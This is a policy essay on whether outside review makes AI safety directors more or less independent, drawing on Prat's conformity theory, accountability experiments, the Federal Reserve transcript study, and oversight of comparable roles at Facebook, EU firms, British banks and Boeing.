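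Outside review probably makes a safety director more independent of management and less independent of the reviewer. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer sees and how it judges. Experiments and a study of the US Federal Reserve give fairly good evidence of how people behave when outsiders may examine their reasoning, but there is almost no such evidence from AI companies.

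### What a director could gain

Outside review can strengthen a safety director's independence because the chief executive can't order the reviewer to agree with him. Suppose he wants her to approve a launch despite three odd results and with fourteen of the forty hacking tests unfinished. Without outside review, she has to persuade him that the odd results matter, and he can reply that she is guessing. If a reviewer will read her file, she can tell him that she would have to explain the missing tests and has no good explanation, even if he still thinks the results are harmless.

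An outside reviewer can also back a safety director in an internal disagreement. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anyone inside the company who had made the same objection could then cite a respected outside opinion, though it is not known whether anyone had.

Outside review could also make a safety director harder to dismiss. A regulator who meets the same director every quarter will notice when someone else turns up, and may ask why. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it did not have to justify the decision to any outside reviewer, as far as outsiders know. A company could agree to tell its reviewer whenever a safety director leaves and to let the two talk privately. This would require little of the company, but it would deter a dismissal only if the company feared what the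 reviewer might do next.

Caputo attributes the independence of agencies such as the Federal Reserve partly to their legal protections and professional culture. A director who regularly defends her work to outside experts might come to care more about their respect and less about her standing with the chief executive. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it at an AI developer.

These benefits depend on the reviewer being at least as demanding as the director. If an auditor who hopes for more work from the company approves her file, the chief executive can ask why she is still worried when the outside experts are satisfied. She would then be in a weaker position than with no review.

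### What she could lose

Outside review can tempt a director to pick whichever decision is easiest to defend. This will probably make her too cautious if she mainly fears an attack on a hospital followed by days of hostile questioning. But if the reviewer thinks most models are safe and treats a blocked launch as a sign of poor judgement, the director has a reason to release the model.

She may also keep her doubts out of the file, which makes it less useful to the reviewer and to her successor.

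Her staff may become less frank for similar reasons. A tester who knows that an attorney general might read his messages may stop sending half-formed worries, which are often what the director most needs to hear just before a launch.

A director may also defer to the reviewer. METR is known for studying whether AI systems can carry out long tasks by themselves. A director who expects METR to read her file might spend an extra day on that subject and a day less on biological weapons. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers raise a similar problem in a chapter on accountability for intelligence analysts in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011). If an agency judges its analysts by how satisfied policymakers are, the analysts may shift their views to support what the policymakers already believe.

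### Prat's theory of the conforming expert

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat shows how this kind of pressure can make an expert ignore what she knows. In his model, an expert chooses between two actions, and the right choice depends on facts her employer can't see. She receives a private signal about those facts, and abler experts get more accurate signals. Neither she nor her employer knows how able she is, but she wants her employer to think she is able.

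The employer might see the consequence (whether the expert turned out to be right), the action (what she chose), or both. If the employer sees only the consequence, the expert does best by being right as often as possible, so she follows her signal. If the employer also sees the action, the expert may do better by ignoring her signal. This happens when able experts take one action more often, which makes it look clever before the outcome is known. An expert whose signal favors the other action is then tempted to take the clever-looking one anyway. The employer gets a worse decision and learns nothing about her ability, because every expert does the same thing.

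In Prat's example, an expert chooses between two actions that are equally likely to be right. An able expert always recognises when one of them is right but can only guess when the other is, and an ordinary expert always guesses. If the employer sees only whether the expert was right, experts follow their own judgement and are right five times in eight. If the employer also sees which action the expert chose, all experts choose the same action and are right half the time.

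Revealing the action does harm only if one signal is much better news about the expert's ability than the other. Otherwise she keeps following her signal, and the employer can judge her more accurately by seeing what she did. The fear of failing visibly also discourages conformity, so an employer that can observe consequences well can safely reveal more about actions. Prat therefore expects organisations to keep decisions secret until their results start to appear. More than thirty countries have open-government codes, and he notes that all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding.

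His theory shows how experts who care about their reputations can come to conform, but not how common this is. He cites as evidence a 1992 study which found that pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund clients discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund clients mostly look at returns. The gap could have other explanations.

### The pressure to release, in numbers

An invented example shows how Prat's mechanism could affect a safety director. Suppose that 80 per cent of new AI models are safe. An able director reads the test results correctly 95 per cent of the time, and an ordinary one 60 per cent of the time. The reviewer thinks any given director is equally likely to be either. It also takes decisions as honest, meaning that it assumes directors release a model when the results reassure them and block it when the results worry them. Over 200 decisions, half of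 them by each type of director, the reviewer would expect this:

| Decision and truth | By able directors | By ordinary directors | Chance that the director is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, safe | 76 | 48 | 0.61 |
| Released, unsafe | 1 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Blocked, safe | 4 | 32 | 0.11 |
| Blocked, unsafe | 19 | 12 | 0.61 |

If the reviewer sees only that a director blocked a model, its belief that she is able falls from 0.50 to 0.34, because able directors made 23 of the 67 blocks. If it sees only that she released a model, its belief rises to 0.58, because able directors made 77 of the 133 releases. Blocking counts against her because most models are safe and ordinary directors raise far more false alarms than able ones. A director who gets a warning and wants to look able therefore has a reason to release the model anyway, since the reviewer's belief will be 0.24 higher than if she blocks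 it.

Now suppose that the truth about every released model eventually comes out. Of the 67 models that set off a warning, 36 are safe. A director who ignores the warning therefore has a 54 per cent chance of looking right, which would put the reviewer's belief at 0.61, and a 46 per cent chance of looking wrong, which would put it at 0.11. The reviewer's belief would average 0.38, and her gain from conforming would shrink from 0.24 to 0.04. If the truth came out only half the time, the gain would be about 0.14.

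The remaining 0.04 exists because a model is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe after a warning. If only 75 per cent of models were safe, a director who released against a warning would expect to lose about 0.03. A reviewer who saw only the decision and thought most models were unsafe would be more impressed by blocks than by releases.

#### When a wrong release costs more

In this example, directors who follow their readings release 9 unsafe models and block 36 safe ones. Directors who release everything release all 40 unsafe models. Following the readings therefore prevents 31 unsafe releases but causes 36 needless blocks. This is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 1.16 times as much harm as a needless block, which is surely true of a model that can shut down a hospital.

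Prat assumes that both mistakes are equally bad and that following the signal is right more often than ignoring it. The first assumption is false in AI safety and the second is false in the example, so his conclusion that seeing consequences helps may not apply. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that when one mistake is worse than the other, an employer can be worse off if it sees the consequences. This may be because a director who wants to be right as often as possible will release a model that is 54 per cent likely to be safe, as in the example above, although hardly anyone would accept a 46 per cent chance of a disaster.

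A reviewer could avoid this by looking at the test results themselves. If it could see the worrying results, its belief would fall to 0.34 whatever the director then did, so she would gain nothing by releasing. But she would gain if those results never reached the file. To remove the temptation to conform, the reviewer therefore needs the raw results from a system that the director and her team can't edit.

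#### What the example leaves out

A sensible reviewer would eventually realise that directors were ignoring their warnings and would stop being impressed by a release. The example also includes only one decision with two options, whereas a real director could explain herself or ask for nine more days to finish the tests. She presumably cares about keeping her job and not hurting people as well as looking competent.

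Outsiders may never learn whether a blocked model was dangerous. When a director blocks a model after a warning, the reviewer's belief about her averages 0.34 whether or not the reviewer finds out. But if the model was dangerous, finding out would raise that belief to 0.61, and without that evidence she gets no credit. For the same reason, a director who blocks harmless models out of timidity escapes blame. A developer could reduce the problem by finishing the tests on blocked models and giving the reviewer the results.

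### What experiments say about accountability

In a typical accountability experiment, some people make a judgement knowing they will have to explain it to someone, while others make it anonymously. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces people's biases, increases them or has no effect.

The effect of review on a person's judgment depends a great deal on the audience. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt a view it will accept instead of working out their own. When they don't know, they are more likely to anticipate objections from several directions and check their own reasoning, as long as they know before making up their minds that they will face an audience. If they find out afterwards, they mostly look for ways to defend what they have already decided.

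Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a judgement, and outcome accountability, in which they answer only for whether it turned out well. The research they reviewed favours process accountability. Someone judged on how carefully she reasoned has less to fear from changing her mind than someone judged on the result.

Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and don't feel under pressure to justify what they have said or done before. These conditions would be hard to arrange for a safety director. METR and the attorneys general have made many of their concerns public, and a director who approved the last model may feel she has to defend that decision when she judges the next model.

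Later research makes process accountability look less dependable. In three studies described in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), people had to combine several clues to make a judgement. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when the task was simple, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Judging a frontier model looks more like the complex tasks. For example, the meaning of three odd hacking results depends on whether the company's monitoring works. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, add that research favouring process accountability has gaps, particularly about relationships between people in an organisation.

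*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a 2019 review, covers 266 experiments. About 83 per cent of this research took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used students, so most of it was done in conditions unlike a boardroom.

Experiments with working professionals give mixed results. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes one in which professional regulators judged conflicting and incomplete information. Its results suggest that accountability may help them remember the information accurately and avoid overweighting whatever they read last. But *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 simulation with staff from advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. A safety director's job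 resembles both, since she weighs incomplete evidence as a regulator does and works among people who want a product to succeed.

### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

A better test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the 19 officials who meet to discuss US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that it had kept nearly word-for-word transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

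In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) compared roughly four years of meetings before the discovery with four years after it. They followed the 19 people who were members at the time. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used machine learning to identify the topics each member discussed. They also separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, from the policy discussion, where they respond to the chairman's proposal.

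The table shows what changed in the policy discussion. The right-hand column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. Both columns give changes as a share of the average before November 1993.

| Per member, per meeting | All members | Newcomers' extra change |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% | No clear difference |
| Statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
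| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions, so Greenspan's fear was at least partly justified. But the overall changes are not conclusive, because the economy also changed over those years, and after 1993 the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks.

The comparison with newcomers is more convincing. Newcomers have more to prove because outsiders know less about their ability, and anything that affected all members equally would not explain why newcomers changed more. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effect.

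Newcomers became more reluctant than veterans to disagree with Greenspan in the policy discussion and kept to a narrower range of topics. But in the discussion of the economy, they cited more data than veterans and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more. Colleagues, including Greenspan, also became more likely to take up topics newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

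That conclusion assumes that influence is a sign of useful information. If a newcomer raised only safe, conventional topics, colleagues might still discuss them later. Hansen and colleagues accept that their results do not prove that interest-rate decisions improved.

Some theories that Hansen and colleagues summarise predict the opposite of conformity, because experts who know how able they are may take unusual positions to look confident. A safety director with an established reputation might therefore block a model partly to show that nobody controls her. The Fed's newcomers did not behave that way, but they had less of a reputation to rely on.

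### Would AI safety directors behave the same way?

Like the SSC, the Fed's committee is a small group of experts who meet in private and have to deal with a powerful executive. Given these similarities and the results of the experiments, SSC members seem likely to prepare more carefully and speak more guardedly if they expect outsiders to read their discussions.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. The Fed's members have a large staff to help them prepare, while the SSC has no visible staff of its own, so the pressure to prepare might have less effect. Publication also differs somewhat from review. The Fed released its transcripts to the public years later, whereas an auditor might question a director within weeks and ask for documents she had left out.

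The Fed study also suggests that protection from dismissal doesn't remove the pressure to conform. The Fed's governors have long, protected terms, and its regional bank presidents serve five-year terms. The main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out every governor except Greenspan. The researchers suggest that presidents may feel more pressure because they also answer to their own banks' boards. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, ambitious president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more gently.

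The claims about what a director could gain from review are mostly conjecture. Neither the experiments nor the Fed study tested whether a reviewer makes it harder for a chief executive to overrule or dismiss someone. No study seems to have tested whether review makes AI safety staff less frank, either. After Kolter testified, SSC members were in roughly the position of Fed officials in October 1993, but outsiders have no transcripts from before and after to measure any change.

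### Which form of review does the least harm?

The form of the review probably matters more than whether there is one.

| Form of review | What it could add | How it could weaken the director | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Catches a mistake while she can still fix it | She waits to hear the reviewer's view and adopts it | Experiments on audiences with known views |
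| After the decision | Leaves the choice to her | She defends it, and the reviewer already knows how it turned out | Experiments on people who had already committed themselves |
| Confidential | Lets the reviewer see sensitive evidence and doubts | Little protection if the reviewer and the company are friendly | Mostly conjecture |
| Public | Makes it harder for management to bury a criticism | She and her staff speak more carefully | The Fed study |
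| Of process | Protects a careful decision that turns out badly | She produces paperwork that shows care | Experiments, with weaker results for complex tasks |
| Of merits | Can detect a bad decision behind a tidy file | The reviewer's opinion replaces hers | Theory and conjecture |

Tetlock's preferred arrangement combines two rows of this table. The director knows in advance that someone will question her decision, but she makes it before learning what that person thinks. A reviewer could achieve this by asking her to write down her reasons before the launch and reading them only afterwards. The reviewer would then be unable to prevent a mistaken launch, so a developer might still want an outside expert to look at the most dangerous models first. The expert could give her test results and questions but withhold any recommendation until she had committed to a decision.

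An auditor can promise in a contract to keep a tester's doubts confidential, but a court could still demand them. In 1974, President Nixon tried to withhold tapes of his conversations from a criminal trial. In a passage that Prat quotes, the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It still ordered him to hand over the tapes.

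The Bank of England found a compromise for its interest-rate committee, according to Hansen and colleagues. Members debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. A safety director could similarly discuss the three odd results with her testers in private and then write a signed explanation for the reviewer. Eight years would be far too long in AI, since a model may be obsolete within one, but members of the Fed's committee changed how they spoke even with a five-year delay.

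Under this compromise, the signed explanation may leave out the best objection raised in private. The reviewer should therefore also get the raw test results, and staff who disagree should be able to add a written dissent or speak to the reviewer alone. Because the review covers the process, the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether it would have launched the model. It would need to judge the merits of the decision only if the director's reasons made no sense given the evidence, such as if the director called the hacking tests reassuring although three results remained unexplained.

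The reviewer would also have to look at refusals, which it would never see if it opened files only after an attack. It could review some decisions at random, including the director's decisions to stop a launch, and announce beforehand that it will do so.

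## What happened when other industries made such roles answerable to outsiders?

Outside review of AI safety directors is too new to judge by its results, but other industries have years of experience with similar jobs. Facebook's privacy officers, European data protection officers, senior managers at British banks and the Boeing employees who certify aircraft all have duties that can conflict with what their employer wants, and each deals with an outside body that has legal powers over the company. Researchers have compared companies' results for only one similar job, the chief risk officer of a bank.

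### Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly breaking a 2012 privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It also agreed to a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and required it to reorganise how it makes decisions about privacy (FTC, 2019).

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook required a privacy committee of independent directors. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) explained for the FTC's majority in *In re Facebook, Inc* that removing a member over good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the voting shares, which is more than Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls. At Anthropic, the same rule would stop the founders from using their 50.1 per cent to remove a member over such work.

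Compliance officers run the privacy programme. The committee approves their appointment, and the company can remove them only if a majority of the committee votes for it. This is close to what Caputo proposed for AI safety teams.

Before Facebook launches a new or changed product, staff must review the privacy risks. If the risks are material, they must also list any other safeguards they knew about and give each reason for not using them. Under a similar rule, the safety director would have to record why nobody had finished the last fourteen hacking tests. Every quarter the compliance officers send these statements to Zuckerberg and to an outside assessor, who must receive them at least 21 days before the committee meets. The FTC can ask for them too. But the order seems to require a description only of products that Facebook launched, so there might be little record of a decision to block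 one.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order. Anyone who signs a false certificate faces civil and criminal penalties, so an officer can't leave all the explaining to the company's lawyers. But she certifies the programme as a whole and doesn't have to defend each product launch.

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, with the government's approval. The assessor meets the committee every quarter without management present. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the committee can remove the assessor only if the FTC agrees, and the FTC can end the appointment itself if the work is poor.

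#### What the FTC later alleged

In its first report, which covered the six months to April 2021, Protiviti found that the main parts of the programme existed but had "gaps and weaknesses" and needed substantial additional work. That isn't very surprising, since the programme was only months old.

The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, went further, alleging that Facebook, by then called Meta, had failed to set up an effective programme. It also accused the company of misleading users about how much data outside apps received and about whom children could talk to on Messenger Kids, although most of that conduct predated the 2020 order. The commissioners voted 3–0, Courthouse News reported, but one, Alvaro Bedoya, had some reservations.

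The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given the assessor something close to a veto over launches, which none of the evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic has.

Meta called the action a "political stunt", according to JD Supra's *In this corner, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2023). At a hearing the next year, Meta's lawyer told the FTC (2024) that the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations, and that the agency couldn't rewrite the order even if they were true. The FTC rejected the argument that it lacked this power in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. Meta had also gone to court, and in May 2025 an appeals court ruled that a federal judge could hear its challenge, according to MLex's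 *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025).

The two sides finished filing their briefs in May 2026, according to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026). At a hearing on 12 November, they were still arguing about whether the court or the FTC had authority over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026). More than five years after Protiviti's report, there was still no final decision on whether Meta's programme was good enough.

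The public can't judge either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the FTC blacked out so much of its 2023 order that readers can't tell which gaps the assessor found. In the public version, the FTC doesn't accuse anyone of signing a false certificate. It also doesn't say whether the privacy committee had pressed management to fix the gaps, which would be the best evidence of whether the committee's protection from Zuckerberg made any difference.

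The order did get the assessor's criticisms out of the company and to the FTC within months. The agency took almost two years to act on them, and then the litigation began.

AI developers could face similar orders. Simons and colleagues thought a court would be unlikely to impose changes to Facebook's governance after a trial, so the FTC negotiated them. California could do the same if it settles its lawsuit against OpenAI.

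A more recent Meta settlement gives outsiders a bigger role. In August 2026 the company settled claims by 29 states that its products harmed young users. Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an auditor, who will publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026). The auditor will also be able to communicate directly with the attorneys general, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026).

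### Data protection officers in Europe

Public bodies and many companies in the European Union must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and checks that they follow it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, an employer may not tell the officer how to do this work, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management.

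The officer must also cooperate with the national privacy regulator and act as its contact point. A regulator can therefore put questions about a product directly to the officer, whereas under the EU's AI Act it can only put them to the company. But the officer has no veto. Management can reject the officer's advice, although EU guidance recommends that it record why.

In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its head of legal affairs, who was also its data protection officer, because it planned to outsource her work. The German courts held that restructuring was not a sufficient reason to dismiss a data protection officer, according to Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws*. German law allows such a dismissal only for reasons serious enough to justify firing someone without notice, according to ETUC's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v. FC*.

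Leistritz argued that requiring just cause to dismiss a data protection officer went beyond the GDPR. In *Leistritz AG v LH*, decided in June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice sided with the officer. As Fajgielski explains in *The Termination of the Employment Contract of a Data Protection Officer*, a country may require just cause even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's privacy work. Without this wider protection, an employer could get rid of an awkward officer by calling the dismissal a reorganisation. The Court also held that national law can't force a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job.

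The other case concerned a conflict of interest. The data protection officer at X-FAB Dresden also chaired its works council, which represents employees, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023). The regional privacy regulator thought the two jobs were incompatible and asked the company to remove him as officer. An outside body that protects an officer's independence may therefore also seek the officer's removal.

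In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union left the German courts to decide whether a company's data protection officer had a conflict of interest, but gave them a test. According to the National Law Review's summary, an officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled against the officer in this case.

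Anthropic would probably fail a similar test. Jared Kaplan was its chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he presumably helped decide how to build the models whose safety he had to judge.

Regulators enforce this rule, usually against the company. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk and audit. Berlin's regulator imposed a €525,000 fine in a similar case in 2022.

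Twenty-five European privacy regulators surveyed organisations and their data protection officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers who replied thought they had the skills they needed and could work independently. But the European Data Protection Board, which published the results in January 2024, found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. Both the officers and their employers had some reason to answer positively, and the survey didn't measure whether companies with stronger officers protected people's data better.

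OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has no visible staff, could have the same trouble even if nobody were allowed to instruct its members.

### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulators do the most to make individuals answer for specific decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that bankers had escaped blame because so many shared responsibility, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and later spread to most financial firms, each firm gives its regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities.

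In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority or the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority must approve a financial firm's senior managers before they start. If the firm then breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators must prove this failure, because Parliament abandoned a plan to make managers prove that they had acted properly. The firm may not pay a manager's fine, so managers have more to lose than most American directors.

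The rules also stop a large bank from removing its head of risk without the board's approval, and they make one named non-executive director responsible for safeguarding the risk department's independence. A regulator could therefore ask that director why the head of risk had left.

HBOS, a large British bank, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004 and replaced him with someone from sales. Moore said he had lost his job for warning that the bank was growing too fast, but HBOS denied that this was the reason. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated the dismissal and found nothing wrong with it. In 2008 HBOS needed a rescue. Moore may have been wrong about why he was dismissed, but KPMG's review made it much harder for anyone else at the bank to repeat his warning.

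The case most like the Thursday launch involved TSB, another British bank. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, £81,620. He had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready to run the system, but had not made sure TSB had enough evidence to support them.

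The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) looked at what Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had asked for before the bank moved to a new IT system in 2018. This kind of review tends to do better in experiments on accountability. A safety director who approved a launch after twenty-six of forty tests would face much the same questions. But the PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, five years after the failure, and an AI company might have released a dozen models in that time.

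Regulators can also punish a chief executive for pursuing critics. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, who ran Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague.

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour, though firms may be reluctant to give their regulator a negative answer. By late 2025, nearly ten years after the regime began, the regulators had fined only a handful of senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. Managers may have become more careful, or such cases may be slow and hard to prove. Managers may also have become better at documenting their care, as the theory of conformity under review would predict.

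Many firms find the regime slow and expensive. In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators proposed changes meant to halve the burden, including requiring advance approval for fewer jobs. An AI version could avoid much of this expense because it would cover only a few companies and perhaps a few dozen people.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether a design or a finished aircraft meets the agency's standards. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything itself, and the people who know a new system best often work for the company that designed it. A regulator of frontier AI would have the same two problems, probably to a greater degree.

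Certifiers may put their employer first. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the certifiers surveyed perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published these figures in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, the aircraft at the centre of the shareholder case against Boeing's board.

The committee also found that some certifiers had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when a new flight-control system activated by mistake. He considered the result catastrophic. The certifiers did not tell the FAA, even though their role gave them a duty to the agency. The same system later contributed to both crashes.

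Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more say over who becomes a certifier and introduced penalties for interfering with certifiers' work. It also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its certification system.

The panel's February 2024 report on Boeing made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised the certifiers' management to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this had helped. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to lay off first, and a rule that covered only dismissal would prevent neither.

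Pressure on certifiers continued after the reforms. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of safety violations over the winter of 2023–24. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the certifier had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. A safety director two days before a launch is in almost exactly the same position. The proposed fine was tiny for Boeing, but the certifier could compare the aircraft with a written standard, and the FAA could penalise the company for the pressure without waiting for a crash.

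The FAA can also take back the certification work it delegates. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that authority only in September 2025. No American regulator could similarly take over the decisions of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group if it lost faith in the group.

### Chief risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer monitors the risks a bank takes, such as lending to borrowers who may not repay. Researchers can study whether these officers make a difference because many banks faced the same crisis in 2007–08.

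In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at about seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was a senior executive, was well paid relative to the chief executive, and worked with a board risk committee that met often and included people with banking experience.

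Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores one year tended to have lower tail risk the next.

Valentina Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) studied several hundred American banks and found that, during the financial crisis, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Nearly all the banks were losing value, so the better results were mostly smaller losses. More conventional signs of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly had no clear link to performance or were associated with worse results.

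In both studies, a cautious board could explain the results attributed to the risk officer. Such a board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also tell the bank's lending staff to take fewer risks, so the bank would do well in a crisis even if the officer had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself in different years. This removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a board that becomes more cautious and then makes both changes at once.

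Share returns are also an awkward measure of safety. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so their losses are a good indication of its risks. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders, like the hospital's patients, and might hardly affect the developer's share price.

However, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), who followed 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010, found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives that later caused trouble. They suggest that other managers felt freer to take risks once an expert was watching, and that many risk officers saw their job as raising profits for a given level of risk.

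This result may be compatible with the others because Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when a bank created the job, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much authority the job carried. An officer with little authority might reassure everyone without preventing anything. Engineers at an AI developer could similarly relax because a safety committee exists, even if it meets rarely and sees only summaries.

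Bank supervisors don't always make up for a weak or missing chief risk officer. Silicon Valley Bank had no one in that role for about eight months in 2022 and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

### Which lessons carry over?

| Role | Protection from management | What outsiders can do | What AI lacks |
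|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's compliance officers | Only the privacy committee can remove them | The FTC can get their reports and punish false certificates | A binding order of this kind |
| EU data protection officers | No instructions, and no dismissal for doing the job | The regulator can contact them directly and fine the employer | A legal duty on the officer to cooperate |
| Heads of risk at large UK banks | The board must approve removal | Regulators approve, question, fine or ban them | Approval of individuals, and many similar firms to compare |
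| Boeing's certifiers | Penalties for interference, but some exposure over pay and layoffs | The FAA can take back their work | A safety certificate that a model needs before release |
| US bank chief risk officers | Varies; some report to the board | Supervisors examine the bank all year | Permanent examiners and long records of losses |

The people in these roles who had some influence could usually bypass the chief executive. Facebook's assessor meets the committee without management, a European officer can talk to the regulator, and the risk officers at the better-performing banks in Aebi's study reported to the board. An AI developer could copy this fairly easily by giving the head of its testing team a regular private meeting with the safety committee.

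Protection from removal is common too, but there is little evidence that it works by itself. At an AI developer, protection would also have to cover pay, especially share grants, which can be worth far more than a salary.

Penalties for people who apply pressure seem underused in AI. The fines against Staley and Boeing did not depend on proof of an accident. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation after they report a danger, but it has no obvious penalty for an executive who pressures a safety director to sign.

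The Boeing comparison is least helpful on standards. An aircraft certifier can check a part against detailed rules that the industry has developed over decades. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still at an early stage. Facebook's assessor had to use procedures generally accepted in its profession, but no such procedures exist for deciding whether three odd hacking results should stop a launch.

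The British approach might transfer better because "reasonable steps" is a flexible standard. A regulator doesn't need a complete science of AI safety to ask why a director accepted a supplier's word or skipped fourteen tests. But it would still need some idea of what careful directors do elsewhere, and there are only a few frontier developers to compare.

Frontier AI companies also lack a permanent supervisor, which matters just as much. The PRA and the FAA have staff who deal with the same companies all year and can notice when a risk officer loses influence. The EU's AI Office might grow into this role, but the American centre that tests models looks too weak for it.

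Facebook is probably the closest US comparison. Simons and colleagues stressed that in this case the FTC was a law enforcement agency, "not a regulator". State attorneys general are in much the same position with OpenAI. If a developer contested an order for as long as Meta has, the models that prompted the order would be obsolete before anyone ruled on whether the safety directors had done their job.
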